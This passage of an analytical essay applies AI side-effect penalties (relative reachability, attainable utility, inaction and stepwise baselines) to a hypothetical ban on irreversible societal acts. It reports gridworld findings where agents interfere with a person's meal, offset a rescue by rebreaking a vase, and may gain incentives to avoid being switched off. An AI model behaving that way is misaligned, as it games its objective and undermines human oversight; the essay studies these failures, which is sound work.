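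An average over known states therefore assumes that an act affects unknown states in about the same proportion as known ones. This may be roughly true for the loss of one forest, but it is false for acts that stop people from discovering things, such as a permanent ban on some area of research. Those are the acts people would most want to prevent during a long period of reflection. The drafters could add a state called "something valuable that nobody has thought of" and ask forecasters how much each act reduces the chance of reaching it. That would make the omission visible, but the forecasters would have no data, and the weight given to this state could easily decide every case.

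Future technology can also make a loss less serious than it looks. People who preserve the DNA of an extinct species may one day be able to restore it, in which case its extinction was never irreversible under the undiscounted formula. Two enforcers who agree on all present facts could therefore disagree about what the law forbids today because they expect different technology in 2300.

### How long a loss must last

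The discount decides which losses count as recoverable. Suppose that in the six-state model people can restore a lost ecosystem after all, but it takes them 200 years, with one step equal to a year:

| Discount per year | Loses the ecosystem | Founds the permanent regime |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.66 |
| 0.999 | 0.09 | 0.67 |
| 1 (no discount) | 0 | 0.67 |

With a discount of 0.99 per year, losing the ecosystem for 200 years is about two-thirds as bad as a dictatorship that lasts forever. With 0.999, it is about a seventh as bad. The length of a step matters just as much. If each step is a decade, recovery takes only 20 steps, so a discount of 0.99 gives 0.09, the same as 0.999 with yearly steps. This problem did not arise in the gridworld experiments that used 0.99, because a step there is one move on the grid.

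Using no discount is also an extreme choice. After past mass extinctions, life took millions of years to become as diverse as before, though with different species. If a description is coarse enough to treat those later species as equivalent, the undiscounted formula would assign no penalty to causing another mass extinction.

Discounting also ignores the losses incurred during a recovery. Krakovna and colleagues note that a state one step away counts as easy to reach even if reaching it involves a large negative reward. A government that could restore a poisoned lake within a year by spending half the national income would have nearly the same score as one that could do it for nothing. They suggest adding a term for these losses, which would require somebody to set another exchange rate.

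An alternative is to state a deadline openly:

$$R_T(x;y) = \max_\pi P\left(N_\pi(x;y) \le T\right)$$

Reachability with a deadline is the best available chance of getting from $x$ to $y$ within $T$ steps. Losing the ecosystem for 200 years scores 0.50 if the deadline is 100 years and 0 if it is 300. The jump is crude, but people can understand and debate a deadline of 100 years much more easily than a discount factor of 0.99.

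Climate scientists already define irreversibility relative to a timescale. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, calls a changed state irreversible on a given timescale if recovery through natural processes takes substantially longer than that timescale. The melting of an ice sheet can therefore be irreversible on a coastal planner's timescale but reversible on a geologist's.

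The IPCC's definition considers recovery through natural processes, whereas reachability assumes the best possible human effort. Suppose a polluted lake would clear by itself in 500 years but engineers could clean it in ten. On a timescale of 50 years, the pollution is irreversible by the IPCC's definition and recoverable by the formula with a deadline. The IPCC's definition doesn't rely on a clean-up that nobody may ever pay for, but "natural" recovery is hard to define for political conditions such as a dictatorship. A law would also need to replace "substantially longer" with a number.

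No single timescale seems to suit a permanent ban. Its supporters care about a future of perhaps billions of years, and on that scale the loss of a city or a language for a thousand years hardly counts. A timescale of one human life would protect people now living, but would count felling an old tree as irreversible. Legislators could set different timescales for different kinds of loss, such as a century for ecosystems and a generation for political rights, but that would amount to listing what they want to protect, which they could do without a formula.

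### Why failure to recover doesn't show permanence

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue that an assessment that measures failure to recover by a given date should report exactly that. They say a claim that the loss is irreversible also needs evidence about the mechanisms that close off every realistic route back. By this standard, enforcers in a disputed case could not treat a loss as permanent just because nobody had reversed it after, say, a hundred years.

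Even a century of survival can be weak evidence that a regime is permanent. Suppose enforcers think a regime is equally likely to be permanent or to have a 1% chance of falling each year. A regime of the second kind has a 37% chance of surviving for a century. If the regime survives that long, the enforcers should raise their probability that it is permanent from 50% to about 73%. If the alternative is a 0.1% chance each year, they should raise it only to about 52%. In 1900, Poland had been without an independent state for 105 years, and it regained one in 1918.

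Evidence about mechanisms can be much stronger and is available earlier. When the last members of a species have died and no genetic material is left, we can tell that the loss is permanent without waiting a century. For a regime, the relevant evidence would be whether its rulers can be replaced when they die, whether its enforcement depends on people who could refuse, and whether opponents could ever gain enough resources to resist. The technology described in *AGI and Lock-in* could change the answers to all three questions. A ban that applies before the act has to rely on this kind of evidence.

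Sienicki and Sienicki also warn against judging a safeguard by how often people recover from the catastrophes that still happen. A safeguard that mostly prevents recoverable catastrophes lowers the recovery rate among those that remain, even though it reduces the total risk. A successful ban on minor irreversible acts could therefore look like a failure if judged by the recovery rate.

### Models of sustainable management

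Some researchers have calculated reachability for models of a whole society, though their approach grew out of research on planetary boundaries rather than AI safety. Planetary boundaries are limits on environmental change, such as a cap on carbon in the atmosphere, that humanity should respect to stay safe. *Topology of sustainable management of dynamical systems with desirable states* (Heitzig, Kittel and colleagues, 2016) classifies the states of a system by whether people can keep it in, or bring it back to, a desirable region. Jobst Heitzig later worked with Ram Potham on the measure of human power.

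The method needs a dividing line between desirable and undesirable states, and a distinction between what happens by default and what people can achieve by managing the system. Kittel, Koch and colleagues (2017), in *Operationalization of Topology of Sustainable Management to Estimate Qualitatively Different Regions*, restate it with two ideas from viability theory, a branch of mathematics about keeping a system within limits. The viability kernel of a region $Y$ is the set of states from which people can keep the system in $Y$ forever:

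$$\text{Viab}(Y) = \{y_0 \in Y : \text{some path from } y_0 \text{ stays in } Y \text{ at all times}\}$$

The capture basin of a target is the set of states from which people can reach the target in a finite time. It is essentially the set of states from which the target has a positive undiscounted reachability. The main classes of state follow from these ideas:

| Class | What is possible from there |
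|---|---|
| Shelter | The system stays desirable forever without management |
| Glade | People can reach a shelter without leaving the desirable region |
| Lake | People can stay in the desirable region by constant management, but can reach a shelter only through the undesirable region |
| Backwater | People can stay in the desirable region by constant management, but can never reach a shelter |
| Eddy | People can return to the desirable region again and again, but can never stay there |
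| Abyss | People can return to the desirable region only a limited number of times |
| Trench | People can never reach the desirable region again |

The remaining classes are for states from which people can still reach a shelter or a backwater but cannot remain in the desirable region on the way. In a lake, people must choose between eventual safety after a bad period and uninterrupted comfort that requires management forever. Some lakes also have a deadline for this choice. The manuscript *Topology of sustainable management in the Earth System* adds a dilemma between uninterrupted safety and greater flexibility, which is similar to the one facing a society that considers a permanent ban.

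In the six-state model, suppose the desirable states are those with an intact ecosystem and either a plural or a federated government. Suppose also that a plural society gradually destroys its ecosystem by default, while a federation protects it. The federation with an intact ecosystem is then a shelter, and the plural society with an intact ecosystem is a glade, because it can federate in time. The other four states are trenches. Dividing the intact ecosystem into nine variants doesn't change these classes, since all nine are desirable and people can move freely between them. The classes depend on which regions people can reach, not on the number of states in them, so they avoid the reversal that affects relative reachability.

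The drawback is that the classification depends on where the boundary of the desirable region is drawn. If the drafters count every state with an intact ecosystem as desirable, and the permanent regime protects nature, then founding the regime moves society from a glade into a shelter, the safest class. The classes also can't grade losses. Under the first definition, losing the ecosystem and founding the regime both lead into a trench, so a society that has done one would not enter a worse class by doing the other. Nor do the classes account for recovery time, because a capture basin includes states from which recovery would take a million years.

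The published calculations use small models. According to Kittel and colleagues, all the models in the 2016 paper had two variables and were analysed by hand. Their own model has three: atmospheric carbon, world economic output, and the stock of knowledge about renewable energy. The desirable region has a maximum for carbon and a minimum for output, and people can manage the system through low growth or by promoting a change of energy source. To find the classes automatically, Kittel and colleagues adapted an existing algorithm that divides the range of each variable into small intervals. They first had to compress the unlimited range of economic output into a finite one and adjust for parts of the system that change at very different speeds.

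A computer can sort the states of a simple three-variable model of the world economy by what remains reachable from each, but such models fall far short of what a ban on irreversible acts would need. If each variable is divided into 100 intervals, three variables make a million cells and ten make $10^{20}$. None of the model's three variables describes who governs, so it could not represent the founding of a permanent regime.

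## What an act is compared with

Most of the scores in the six-state model so far have assumed that the world would have stood still without the act. Real societies change by themselves. Ecosystems die of disease, and governments merge or collapse, without anybody doing anything that a ban would cover. A score therefore depends on the baseline, the state $s'_t$ in the general penalty, as well as on the deviation measure. Krakovna and colleagues tested three baselines, each with several deviation measures:

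- The starting-state baseline is the world as it was at the outset, $s_0$.
- The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now had the agent never acted, $s_t^{(0)}$.
- The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be now had the agent skipped only its latest act, $s_t^{(t-1)}$.

### The world as it was

To test the starting-state baseline, Krakovna and colleagues built a gridworld called Sushi. A dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt, one square for each action the agent takes, and a hungry person eats it at the end of the belt. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, which takes the same number of steps whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt on the way, so its task gives it no reason to touch the sushi.

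With the starting state as the baseline, agents that used relative reachability or attainable utility took the sushi off the belt before anyone could eat it. Eating the dish makes every state that contains it unreachable, and the agents avoided the penalty for this by stopping the meal, which Krakovna and colleagues call interference. These agents scored 0 on a scale where 0 means interference and 1 is the best possible result, while an agent without any penalty scored 0.8. Agents with the unreachability penalty did not interfere, but only because they could not return to the starting state whatever they did, so the penalty was always at its maximum and did not affect their choices.

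Suppose a language has 300 speakers left and their children prefer to speak another one. If outcomes are compared with the starting state, the death of the language counts as a loss, and enforcers who wanted to keep the score low would have to make the children learn it. This baseline also gives everybody the same score, whether they suppressed the language or never heard of it, so the score can't be used to tell who caused the loss.

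Turner and colleagues point out that each baseline depends on an assumption about how the world came to suit people's goals. For the starting-state baseline, the assumption is that the world was already well arranged at the outset. This is awkward for supporters of a long reflection, whose main argument is that people today may be badly wrong about what is good.

The starting-state baseline has two advantages for a law. First, the starting state is a matter of record, so nobody has to forecast what would have happened otherwise, and rival enforcers are more likely to agree. Second, the baseline is harder to evade in one respect. In the off-switch test by Krakovna and colleagues, every penalty that used it made the agent leave the switch alone, probably because disabling the switch was irreversible, whereas penalties that counted only losses failed with the inaction baseline.

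### The world if the actor had never acted

The inaction baseline removes the problem in Sushi. The person would have eaten the dish even if the agent had done nothing, so its disappearance does not count as a deviation from the baseline. Every penalty with this baseline came close to the best possible result.

Comparing the world with one where the agent never acted causes a problem in the Vase gridworld, where a vase on a conveyor belt will break if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off the belt, and each attempt lasts 20 steps. Agents with discounted relative reachability took the vase off, collected the points and then put it back on the belt, where it broke. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting. The vase breaks in the world where the agent never acted, so an agent that leaves it whole is penalized at every later step for the difference. The agent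 can end the penalty by putting the vase back and letting it break.

Whether offsetting occurred depended on the deviation measure. Undiscounted relative reachability that counted only losses did not cause it, because taking a vase off a belt is reversible and so had no penalty to offset. Every version that penalised gains as well as losses caused offsetting.

The same thing happens in the six-state model. Suppose a disease is about to kill the ecosystem of a society with a plural government, and an agency saves it. If the agency had not acted, the ecosystem would be lost and three states would be reachable, whereas all six are reachable in the actual world. If gains count, the agency's undiscounted score is 3/6, or 0.5, for as long as the ecosystem survives, and it falls to 0 if the agency then destroys the ecosystem. If only losses count and the discount is 0.99, the score is about 0.005,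 because the states without an ecosystem are now one step further away. The agency could remove even this tiny penalty by undoing its work.

For a society, an undiscounted measure that counts only losses is by far the safest one to pair with the inaction baseline. This pairing was also the only design using the inaction baseline among those that Krakovna and colleagues found to work best across their tests.

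### The world if the actor had skipped one act

Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to prevent offsetting. The agent is penalized at most once for taking the vase off the belt, and from then on the baseline includes the saved vase. Putting the vase back would then count as a new act that breaks it. All the penalties with this baseline passed both the Sushi and Vase environments, and in Turner's own tests AUP passed both equivalent environments only with this baseline.

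*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses the baseline for an agent that imagines the effects of its actions before it takes them, because the agent then gets no repeated penalty for one action and no penalty for not acting.

Comparing each act with doing nothing, one step at a time, can miss delayed effects. Suppose an agent drops a vase from a tall building. One step later the vase is still whole, so the world looks much the same as if the agent had held on to it. By the time the vase hits the ground, the agent is doing something else, and skipping that later act would not save the vase, so the breakage does not show up in any of the comparisons.

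The remedy is an inaction rollout, a forecast of what follows if the agent does nothing from a given state onwards. The agent makes one forecast from the actual state and another from the baseline state, and compares the two. Turner and colleagues compared them at a single future moment, nine steps into the attempt, which misses anything that happens later. Krakovna and colleagues add up all future moments, with less weight on later ones:

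$$RV_x(s_t) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, V_x\!\left(s^{(t)}_{t+k}\right)$$

Here $s^{(t)}_{t+k}$ is the state $k$ steps later if the agent does nothing after time $t$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor for the forecast. For relative reachability, $V_x$ is the reachability of a particular state $x$. The factor $(1-\gamma)$ makes the weights add up to 1. The penalty is then

$$d = \sum_x w_x \max\left(RV_x(s'_t) - RV_x(s_t),\ 0\right)$$

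with a weight $w_x$ of one divided by the number of states. If the agent puts a vase on a belt, the vase breaks two steps later and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the two forecasts agree for the first two terms and differ in all the rest. Those have a total weight of $0.9^2$, or 0.81. Each state with a whole vase therefore loses 0.81 of its reachability instead of 0 without the rollout.

The forecast discount, which is separate from the discount inside reachability, is a problem when harm is slow because the score depends heavily on its value. If an act will destroy the ecosystem in 50 years, all the years after that have a combined weight of about 0.005 with a yearly discount of 0.9, and about 0.61 with 0.99. The act's score is half that weight, or about 0.003 in the first case and 0.30 in the second.

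### A firm and a dying ecosystem

The three baselines each give a different answer in a simple case. In the six-state model, suppose a disease will kill the ecosystem in year 2 unless people protect it, and nobody will. In year 1 a firm clears the whole ecosystem for land. Enforcers judge the firm in year 3 with undiscounted reachability, and the rollouts have a discount of 0.9 a year.

| Baseline | Firm clears the ecosystem | Firm does nothing |
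|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Inaction | 0 | 0 |
| Stepwise inaction with rollouts | 0.05 | 0 |

Compared with the starting state, half the states are out of reach whether or not the firm cleared the ecosystem, so its score is the same either way. Under the inaction baseline, the ecosystem would have been dead by year 3 anyway, so the firm incurs no penalty. Stepwise inaction compares the year of the clearing with a year in which the ecosystem was still alive and people could have saved it. Three of the six states were within reach for that one extra year, and the year has a weight of 0.1, so the score is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05.

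The stepwise score seems the most sensible of the three, because it increases with the time the ecosystem had left. It is 0.33 if the disease would have taken ten years, and 0.50 if there was no disease. The inaction score depends on the year in which enforcers make the comparison. It is 0.50 in year 1, when the ecosystem would still have been alive, and 0 from year 2 on. A law that used the inaction baseline would have to specify the year of comparison.

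The result also depends on what other people would have done. Suppose campaigners had a 60% chance of getting the ecosystem permanently protected in year 2. The inaction score in year 3 would rise to 0.30 and the stepwise score to 0.32. The firm's lawyers would therefore try to show that the campaign had no chance of success, and the firm would have a reason to undermine it.

The two inaction baselines also give low scores to people who do damage that someone else would otherwise have done. Suppose there is no disease, but a second firm would have cleared the ecosystem in year 2 if the first had not done so in year 1. The first firm's scores are those in the table. The second firm did nothing, so it scores 0. The society has lost its ecosystem and neither firm scores above 0.05, although together they could have left it alone. Enforcers could avoid this by asking what would have happened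 if both firms had done nothing, but they would have to decide whom to group together, just as they had to decide whose abilities to measure.

### What doing nothing means

In a gridworld, doing nothing is one of the available actions. Armstrong and Levinstein wanted a definition that would also work for a real machine, so they compared its acts with the world in which nobody ever succeeds in turning the AI on. They imagine sending the start signal through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it, so that "the AI never started" is an event with a probability the designers can reason about. They note that even then, the builders would probably just press the switch again.

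Unlike a machine that can be switched off, a firm, a government or humanity has no single state that counts as inaction. For a firm, inaction might mean that nobody founded it, that it closed for a year, or that it carried on as before without starting anything new. If nobody had founded it, a rival would probably have the same customers. For a government, the meaning depends on the constitution. In the United States, many agencies close if Congress passes no budget, while in Spain the previous year's budget carries over. Failing to pass a budget would therefore have a high impact in the United States and almost none in Spain.

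When doing nothing would cause a disaster, comparing an act with inaction makes other harm look acceptable. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving a car on a winding road. Doing nothing at any moment would cause a crash, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, which the crash would have ruined anyway. Lindner and colleagues make the same point about a car on a motorway and conclude that the stepwise baseline is especially unsuitable for such tasks. Comparing with inaction from the start does not always help, because the agent may have taken over the wheel from a person when the car was already moving.

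In much of modern life, as on the winding road, doing nothing can be disastrous. If the operators of a nuclear power station walked away, they might cause a meltdown, so a small radiation leak would score zero compared with inaction. If all eight billion people did nothing, most would be dead within weeks, so a ban that compared humanity's acts with that baseline would permit nearly everything.

Krakovna and colleagues suggest a better default for the car, such as following the road, but say that it is hard to define one without referring to a particular task. Lindner and colleagues suggest that experts could write a safe default policy for each kind of system, but this takes time and is not always possible. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a proposal by Vanessa Kosoy to judge an agent against one that always hands the decision to a human. Similarly, an AI enforcer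 could be compared with human officials deciding the same cases, which is a more natural baseline for the AI but provides none for the officials themselves.

These suggestions reflect a disagreement about what a baseline is for. Lindner and colleagues say that it should represent a safe policy. In their 2020 paper on future tasks, Krakovna and colleagues say that it should represent what happens by default, even if that is bad, because it is meant to filter out events that the agent didn't cause. Both positions are reasonable for a robot, whose designers are responsible for the rest of the world. For a ban, the choice of baseline determines whether people have a duty to prevent losses. A government that lets a curable disease destroy a forest scores 0 if the baseline is what happens by default. If the baseline is a safe policy, the government has violated the ban by failing to act, and somebody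 has to define what a safe government would have done.

In negligence cases, courts use an intermediate standard, comparing the defendant with a reasonable person in the same position. A ban could similarly compare an operator with what people normally expect of operators. The leak would then count, because people expect reactors not to leak. But expectations come from existing practice, so clearing forest would not count in a country where every landowner does it.

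### Carbon emissions

Climate change is a case where these choices matter a great deal, and people have argued for decades about which baseline to use. In its 2021 assessment, the IPCC estimated that people emitted about 2,390 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between 1850 and 2019. Its best estimate was that every 1,000 billion tonnes warm the Earth's surface by 0.45°C (likely range 0.27°C to 0.63°C). The concentration of carbon dioxide in the air rose from about 278 parts per million in 1750 to 410 in 2019.

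With a starting-state baseline, the main question is which date to use as the start. Between 1750 and 2019, the concentration of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere rose by 47%, mostly because of countries that industrialised early. A 2019 baseline would leave out that rise and every country's earlier emissions. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 measured most industrial countries' emissions against their 1990 levels. Russia's target was to stay at its 1990 level, which it could do without any climate policy because its emissions had fallen sharply when its economy collapsed after the end of the Soviet Union.

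The inaction baseline needs a separate counterfactual for every emitter. A coal-fired power station that emits 5 million tonnes of CO2 a year for 40 years adds 0.2 billion tonnes in total, which causes about 0.0001°C of warming by the IPCC's best estimate. The station is responsible for nearly all of that warming if its customers would otherwise have bought electricity from a wind farm, but for almost none of it if they would have bought from another coal-fired station. The same arithmetic gives about 1.1°C for all of humanity's emissions since 1850. But without those emissions there would have been no coal-powered industry, so the comparison would mix the warming with nearly everything else that has happened since.

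The stepwise baseline avoids these long histories by comparing each year's emissions with doing nothing that year. The result then depends on what doing nothing means. If it means switching the power station off, running it for another year is an act that contributes to the warming. If it means leaving the station running, emitting is the default and scores 0, and closing the station is the act that enforcers would examine. Owners would argue for the second reading, and a power station does keep running unless somebody decides to stop it.

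The rollout discount matters too. The IPCC's 2013 assessment found that 15% to 40% of emitted carbon dioxide stays in the air for more than a thousand years. Suppose that one year's emissions make it inevitable that an ice sheet will disappear a century later. The ice is there for the first hundred years in both forecasts, so they differ only in the later years, which have a total weight of about 0.00003 at a yearly discount of 0.9 and 0.37 at 0.99. The discount that gave a sensible answer for the dying ecosystem would therefore give the loss of the ice sheet almost no weight. However, no single year of any one country's emissions is likely to determine whether an ice sheet survives, and scoring each act separately also misses small losses that add up.

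The stepwise baseline gives an emitter the same score whether or not it later removes the carbon it has put in the air, because that carbon is now part of the default. The inaction baseline would reward removal, because removal brings the world closer to what it would have been without the emissions. This is another case of offsetting, but one that nearly everybody would want.

### When people should undo what they did

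Krakovna and her colleagues came to the same view in their 2020 paper. In the 2019 revision of their paper on relative reachability, they had treated offsetting as a fault and recommended stepwise inaction. In 2020 they instead recommended comparing with inaction from the beginning. This comparison is part of the future-tasks method, which rewards the agent for being able to do what somebody may want next.

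Under their definition, an extra reward creates an incentive to interfere if, in a world where the agent has no task, the default course of action is not the best way to earn that reward. Simply rewarding future options can have this effect. In their two-state example, the world drifts from one state to the other unless the agent stops it. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent rewarded for future options stops the drift once there is more than about a 1% chance that somebody will want the old state back. An enforcer told to preserve humanity's options, without any baseline, could have the same reason to block ordinary change.

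The remedy is to imagine two agents that both attempt the future task. One starts from the actual state $s$ and the other from the state $s'$ that the default policy would have produced. The reward arrives only when both have reached the goal, so the value of the task is

$$V(s, s') = \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{\max(N(s),\ N(s'))}\right]$$

where $N$ is the number of steps each agent takes. If somebody would have eaten the sushi by default, the second agent can never do anything with it. Tasks that involve the sushi then drop out for the first agent as well, and it gains nothing by saving the dish. In Sushi, agents with the exact method and no baseline interfered in every attempt, and with a baseline they never did. When a neural network estimated the values, the averages were 0.64 and 0.05 per attempt.

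The argument for comparing an act with never having acted uses an example in which an agent has to go from a house to a shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. With stepwise inaction and rollouts, the agent gets a penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door, because the forecast assumes that it does nothing afterwards. Closing the door later does not remove this penalty. Once the agent is outside, its acts are compared with doing nothing from that point, which leads to a broken vase, so it has no reason to close the door. If the comparison is instead with never having acted, the vase would be whole, so the agent has a reason to go back and close the door.

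Suppose a drilling company, in the agent's position, drills a well that will poison the groundwater unless somebody plugs it. Under the stepwise baseline, enforcers would blame the drilling for all of the poisoning, even if the company intends to plug the well. A strict ban would then forbid the well, and a lenient one would allow it without penalizing the company for leaving it unplugged. Lindner and colleagues trace part of the problem to the rollouts, which assume that the agent does nothing after the act being judged. If the agent jumps, for example, the forecast can't include its landing. They suggest forecasts in which the agent carries on with its own plan. Enforcers would then judge the drilling and the plugging together, and could demand a deposit that covers the cost of plugging in case the company changes its mind.

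The method in the 2020 paper must still prevent harmful offsetting, in which the agent puts the rescued vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues distinguish harmful from useful offsetting by asking whether the effect being undone is part of the objective. The open door is only a means of getting to the shop, but the whole vase is the purpose of the rescue. They suggest leaving this distinction to the task reward, which the agent should receive at every step while the task remains done. An agent that receives 1 for each step the vase is whole has no reason to break it.

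Lindner and colleagues agree that some offsetting is desirable but raise three objections to the fix. First, the reward for keeping the task done may be large enough that the agent ignores harmful effects of the finished task. Second, many tasks have no clear moment of completion. Third, an agent that keeps receiving reward after it has finished has a reason to avoid being switched off. They propose using a causal graph instead, a diagram of which events cause which others. The agent may undo any effect except those that follow from reaching its goal. They admit that this works only for tasks with a definite goal state and leave the general case open.

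Suppose a government drains a marsh to get rid of malaria. On the causal account, the saved lives follow from reaching the goal, so nothing should encourage the government to undo that benefit, but it should restore the lost birds if it can. This good result depends on how the government describes its goal. If the stated goal is to replace the marsh with farmland, the loss of the birds follows from that goal and needs no remedy. A robot's designer sets its goal and has no reason to misstate it, but governments and firms set their own goals and would learn to state them broadly to avoid having to remedy harm.

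Rewarding people for undoing harm also gives them a reason to cause it. Under the United Nations' Clean Development Mechanism, factories earned carbon credits for destroying HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas that is a by-product of making a refrigerant. The credits were worth so much that critics accused some factories of making more refrigerant to have more gas to destroy. The European Union stopped accepting the credits in 2013. A ban should probably let a later repair reduce the score for an earlier loss, but never below what the score would have been without either act.

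A possible compromise is to restart the inaction baseline whenever a society accepts a change as complete. After a vote, the drained marsh would become part of the baseline, and nobody would have an incentive to bring the malaria back. Until the vote, the government would remain responsible for the side effects. But each vote would also stop earlier harms from counting against the government, so it would want to hold the vote early.

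### Acts that change everything

Both inaction baselines require people to know what would have happened otherwise, and in some systems even the smallest act changes the outcome. The weather, for example, is chaotic, meaning that tiny differences grow until two histories share only their general climate. Lindner and colleagues point out that in such an environment, the actual state will differ fundamentally from the baseline state after any action. A high penalty weight then produces an agent that never moves, and a weight low enough to let it move may also let it cause real harm. This is crippling if ordinary movement has such effects, though they think it is tolerable if only unusual actions, such as firing a weapon, do.

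The problem gets worse as an agent's forecasts improve. An agent with a powerful physics engine can predict how its footsteps will affect next year's storms, so its penalty includes those effects, while a poor model would leave them out. Describing the world more coarsely helps only partly, because any useful description would still show which city a storm strikes.

Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter has apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice instead of Bob as a result, and Alice wins. The breakfast changed who governs, but they argue that it should not count as a high-impact act, because any number of trivial events could have changed the result of such a close election. They propose judging impact by what anyone could have predicted beforehand. If Alice's chance of winning was 50% with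 either breakfast, the breakfast had no impact.

The difference is large in the six-state model. Suppose that storms and diseases give the ecosystem a 50% chance of dying in the next thousand years, and that any act, even serving breakfast, completely reshuffles the weather without changing that chance. Enforcers compare the actual world after a thousand years with a simulation of one world in which the act did not happen. If the act is serving breakfast, there is a 25% chance that the ecosystem is dead in the actual world and alive in the simulation, which gives a score of 0.5. Serving breakfast therefore scores 0.125 on average, and deliberately destroying the ecosystem scores only twice as much, 0.25. The errors do not cancel, because relative reachability counts losses and ignores gains. If the enforcers compare probabilities instead, breakfast scores 0 and the destruction still scores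 0.25.

Lindner and colleagues propose, in general terms, defining impact as some measure of the distance between two probability distributions over states. The first, $p(s_t \mid A)$, is conditioned on what the agent did, and the second, $p(s_t \mid B)$, on the baseline actions. Both average over every disturbance that did not come from the agent. In 2021 they knew of nobody who had turned this into a working penalty. The likelihood version of relative reachability would be one way to do it, since it already compares probabilities instead of single histories.

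*Counterfactual Quotient Models* (2026) similarly defines an action's effect as the expected number of times each kind of future event will occur after the action, counting later events less, minus the same number for a reference case. The result is positive for events the action makes more likely and negative for events it makes less likely. It does not depend on any goal, but anyone can then judge it by their own goals. This would suit a law well, because enforcers could publish one list of changes and let everyone argue about which ones matter.

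Averages have a cost, however. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is concerned with actions that are better on average but leave some individuals worse off. It defines the harm rate of action $a$ compared with action $a'$, for people in condition $x$, as

$$HR(x; a, a') = \Pr\left(Y(a) < Y(a') \mid X = x\right)$$

where $Y(a)$ is the outcome a person would have under action $a$. A treatment that cures two patients and kills a third does well on average and has a harm rate of one in three. But this definition compares two histories of the same person, so it brings back the problem of chaos. A new bus timetable changes who is on which road at what time. If everybody's risk of a fatal accident that year is 1 in 10,000 under both timetables and the accidents fall on different people, the harm rate is about 1 in 10,000, although nobody's risk has changed.

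Krakovna and colleagues also give a reason to prefer comparing single histories to comparing probabilities. In their example, an agent is in a room with a vase, and there is a 10% chance that a person will walk in and knock it over. They want the agent to leave the person alone in that 10% of cases and to avoid breaking the vase in the other 90%. If only probabilities were compared, the agent could lock the person out and break the vase itself one time in ten, because the probability of a broken vase would still be 10%. So they would compare the agent's result with what would have happened in that particular case, with the same chance events. A programmer can do this in a simulation by running it again with the same random numbers, but Krakovna and colleagues say it is unclear how to do it anywhere else.

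Enforcers who judge an act in advance have to compare probabilities, since nobody yet knows which chance events will occur. The results will depend on who is forecasting. Today, giving the deciding voter apricots for breakfast has no predictable effect on an election. If an AI system could work out that apricots would make the voter choose Alice, serving them would raise her chance of winning from 50% to nearly 100%, and a ban that compared probabilities would treat the breakfast as a choice of government.

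## From a score to a rule that forbids

Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation (AUP) began as penalties subtracted from an agent's reward, so the agent still acts whenever the reward exceeds the penalty. A ban instead sets a limit on the score and forbids only acts that score above it, however much people would gain from them.

### A price and a limit

Some researchers already use reachability as a limit. In work on safe exploration, which tries to keep an agent from doing lasting damage while it learns, the agent avoids any action that makes returning to its starting state too unlikely. Krakovna and colleagues rejected this as a general rule because it would forbid breaking eggs to make an omelette, however large the reward. They add that explicit constraints tend to suit only one task and take a lot of human work to write. Both objections also apply to a society, where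 the rule would forbid dams, vaccines and new cities regardless of their benefits.

The two forms are closely related in theory. Suppose an agent wants the act $a$ with the highest reward $r(a)$ among those whose score $d(a)$ is at most $\epsilon$. The standard way to solve such a problem is to drop the limit and maximise

$$r(a) - \beta\,\big(d(a) - \epsilon\big)$$

where $\beta$ is a number known as the Lagrange multiplier. Since $\beta\epsilon$ is the same for every act, it doesn't affect the choice, and what remains is the penalised reward from before. Lindner and colleagues therefore describe the penalty weight as the multiplier on an implied set of constraints. If no task can earn the robot more than 10 points, a weight of 20 means that it will never do anything with a score above 0.5, because the penalty would exceed 10. A weight of 40 implies a limit of 0.25. In a society the possible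 gain has no such ceiling, so a fixed weight implies no fixed limit, and a large enough promise pays for any loss.

For some problems, no weight reproduces a given limit, as Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) show in *Position*, a paper on training neural networks. In their simplest example, every weight below 1 gives a solution that ignores the limit, and every weight above 1 gives one that is far stricter than the limit requires and does much worse on the main objective. The same thing happens with relative reachability in the room with a hundred vases, if the robot earns 1 point for each vase it smashes. Breaking $n$ vases scores $1 - 2^{-n}$, so each further vase adds less to the score than the one before but still earns 1 point. The robot therefore smashes every vase if the weight is below 100 and none if it is above 100. A limit of 0.8 on the score would let it smash two,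 but no weight makes it stop there.

Lindner and colleagues point out that a designer who starts with a high penalty weight and lowers it in steps may go straight from an agent that does nothing to one that does something unsafe. In an example from Ramirez and colleagues, it takes seven full training runs to find a weight that produces a network of the required size, and a society cannot be rerun to tune a weight this way.

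Ramirez and colleagues also argue that limits allow more accountability than penalties, which matters for a law. Lowering a penalty weight relaxes a requirement but can pass for routine tuning, whereas raising a stated limit is a visible change that people can contest. A government that said "we have adjusted the coefficient" would probably face fewer questions than one that said "we now permit twice as much irreversible loss". Ramirez and colleagues don't recommend limits for everything, because penalties suit soft preferences and a system that meets its limit on the training data may break it elsewhere.

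### Fifty acts that each pass

Suppose the limit is 0.05 and cleared forest never grows back. Losing the whole ecosystem scored 0.5 in the six-state model, and the drafters now divide that score equally among fifty levels of forest cover. A firm that clears one fiftieth of the forest puts one level out of reach and scores 0.01, a fifth of the limit. If fifty firms do the same, each acts lawfully, but together they destroy the ecosystem, with a total score of 0.5, ten times the limit.

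Describing the forest as fifty separate plots, each standing or cleared, causes the opposite problem. The plots behave like the vases, so the first clearance scores 0.5 and the law forbids it. But if a fire destroys four plots, clearing a fifth scores about 0.03 when enforcers compare it with the moment before. Every later clearance scores less, so the law no longer protects any of the 46 remaining plots.

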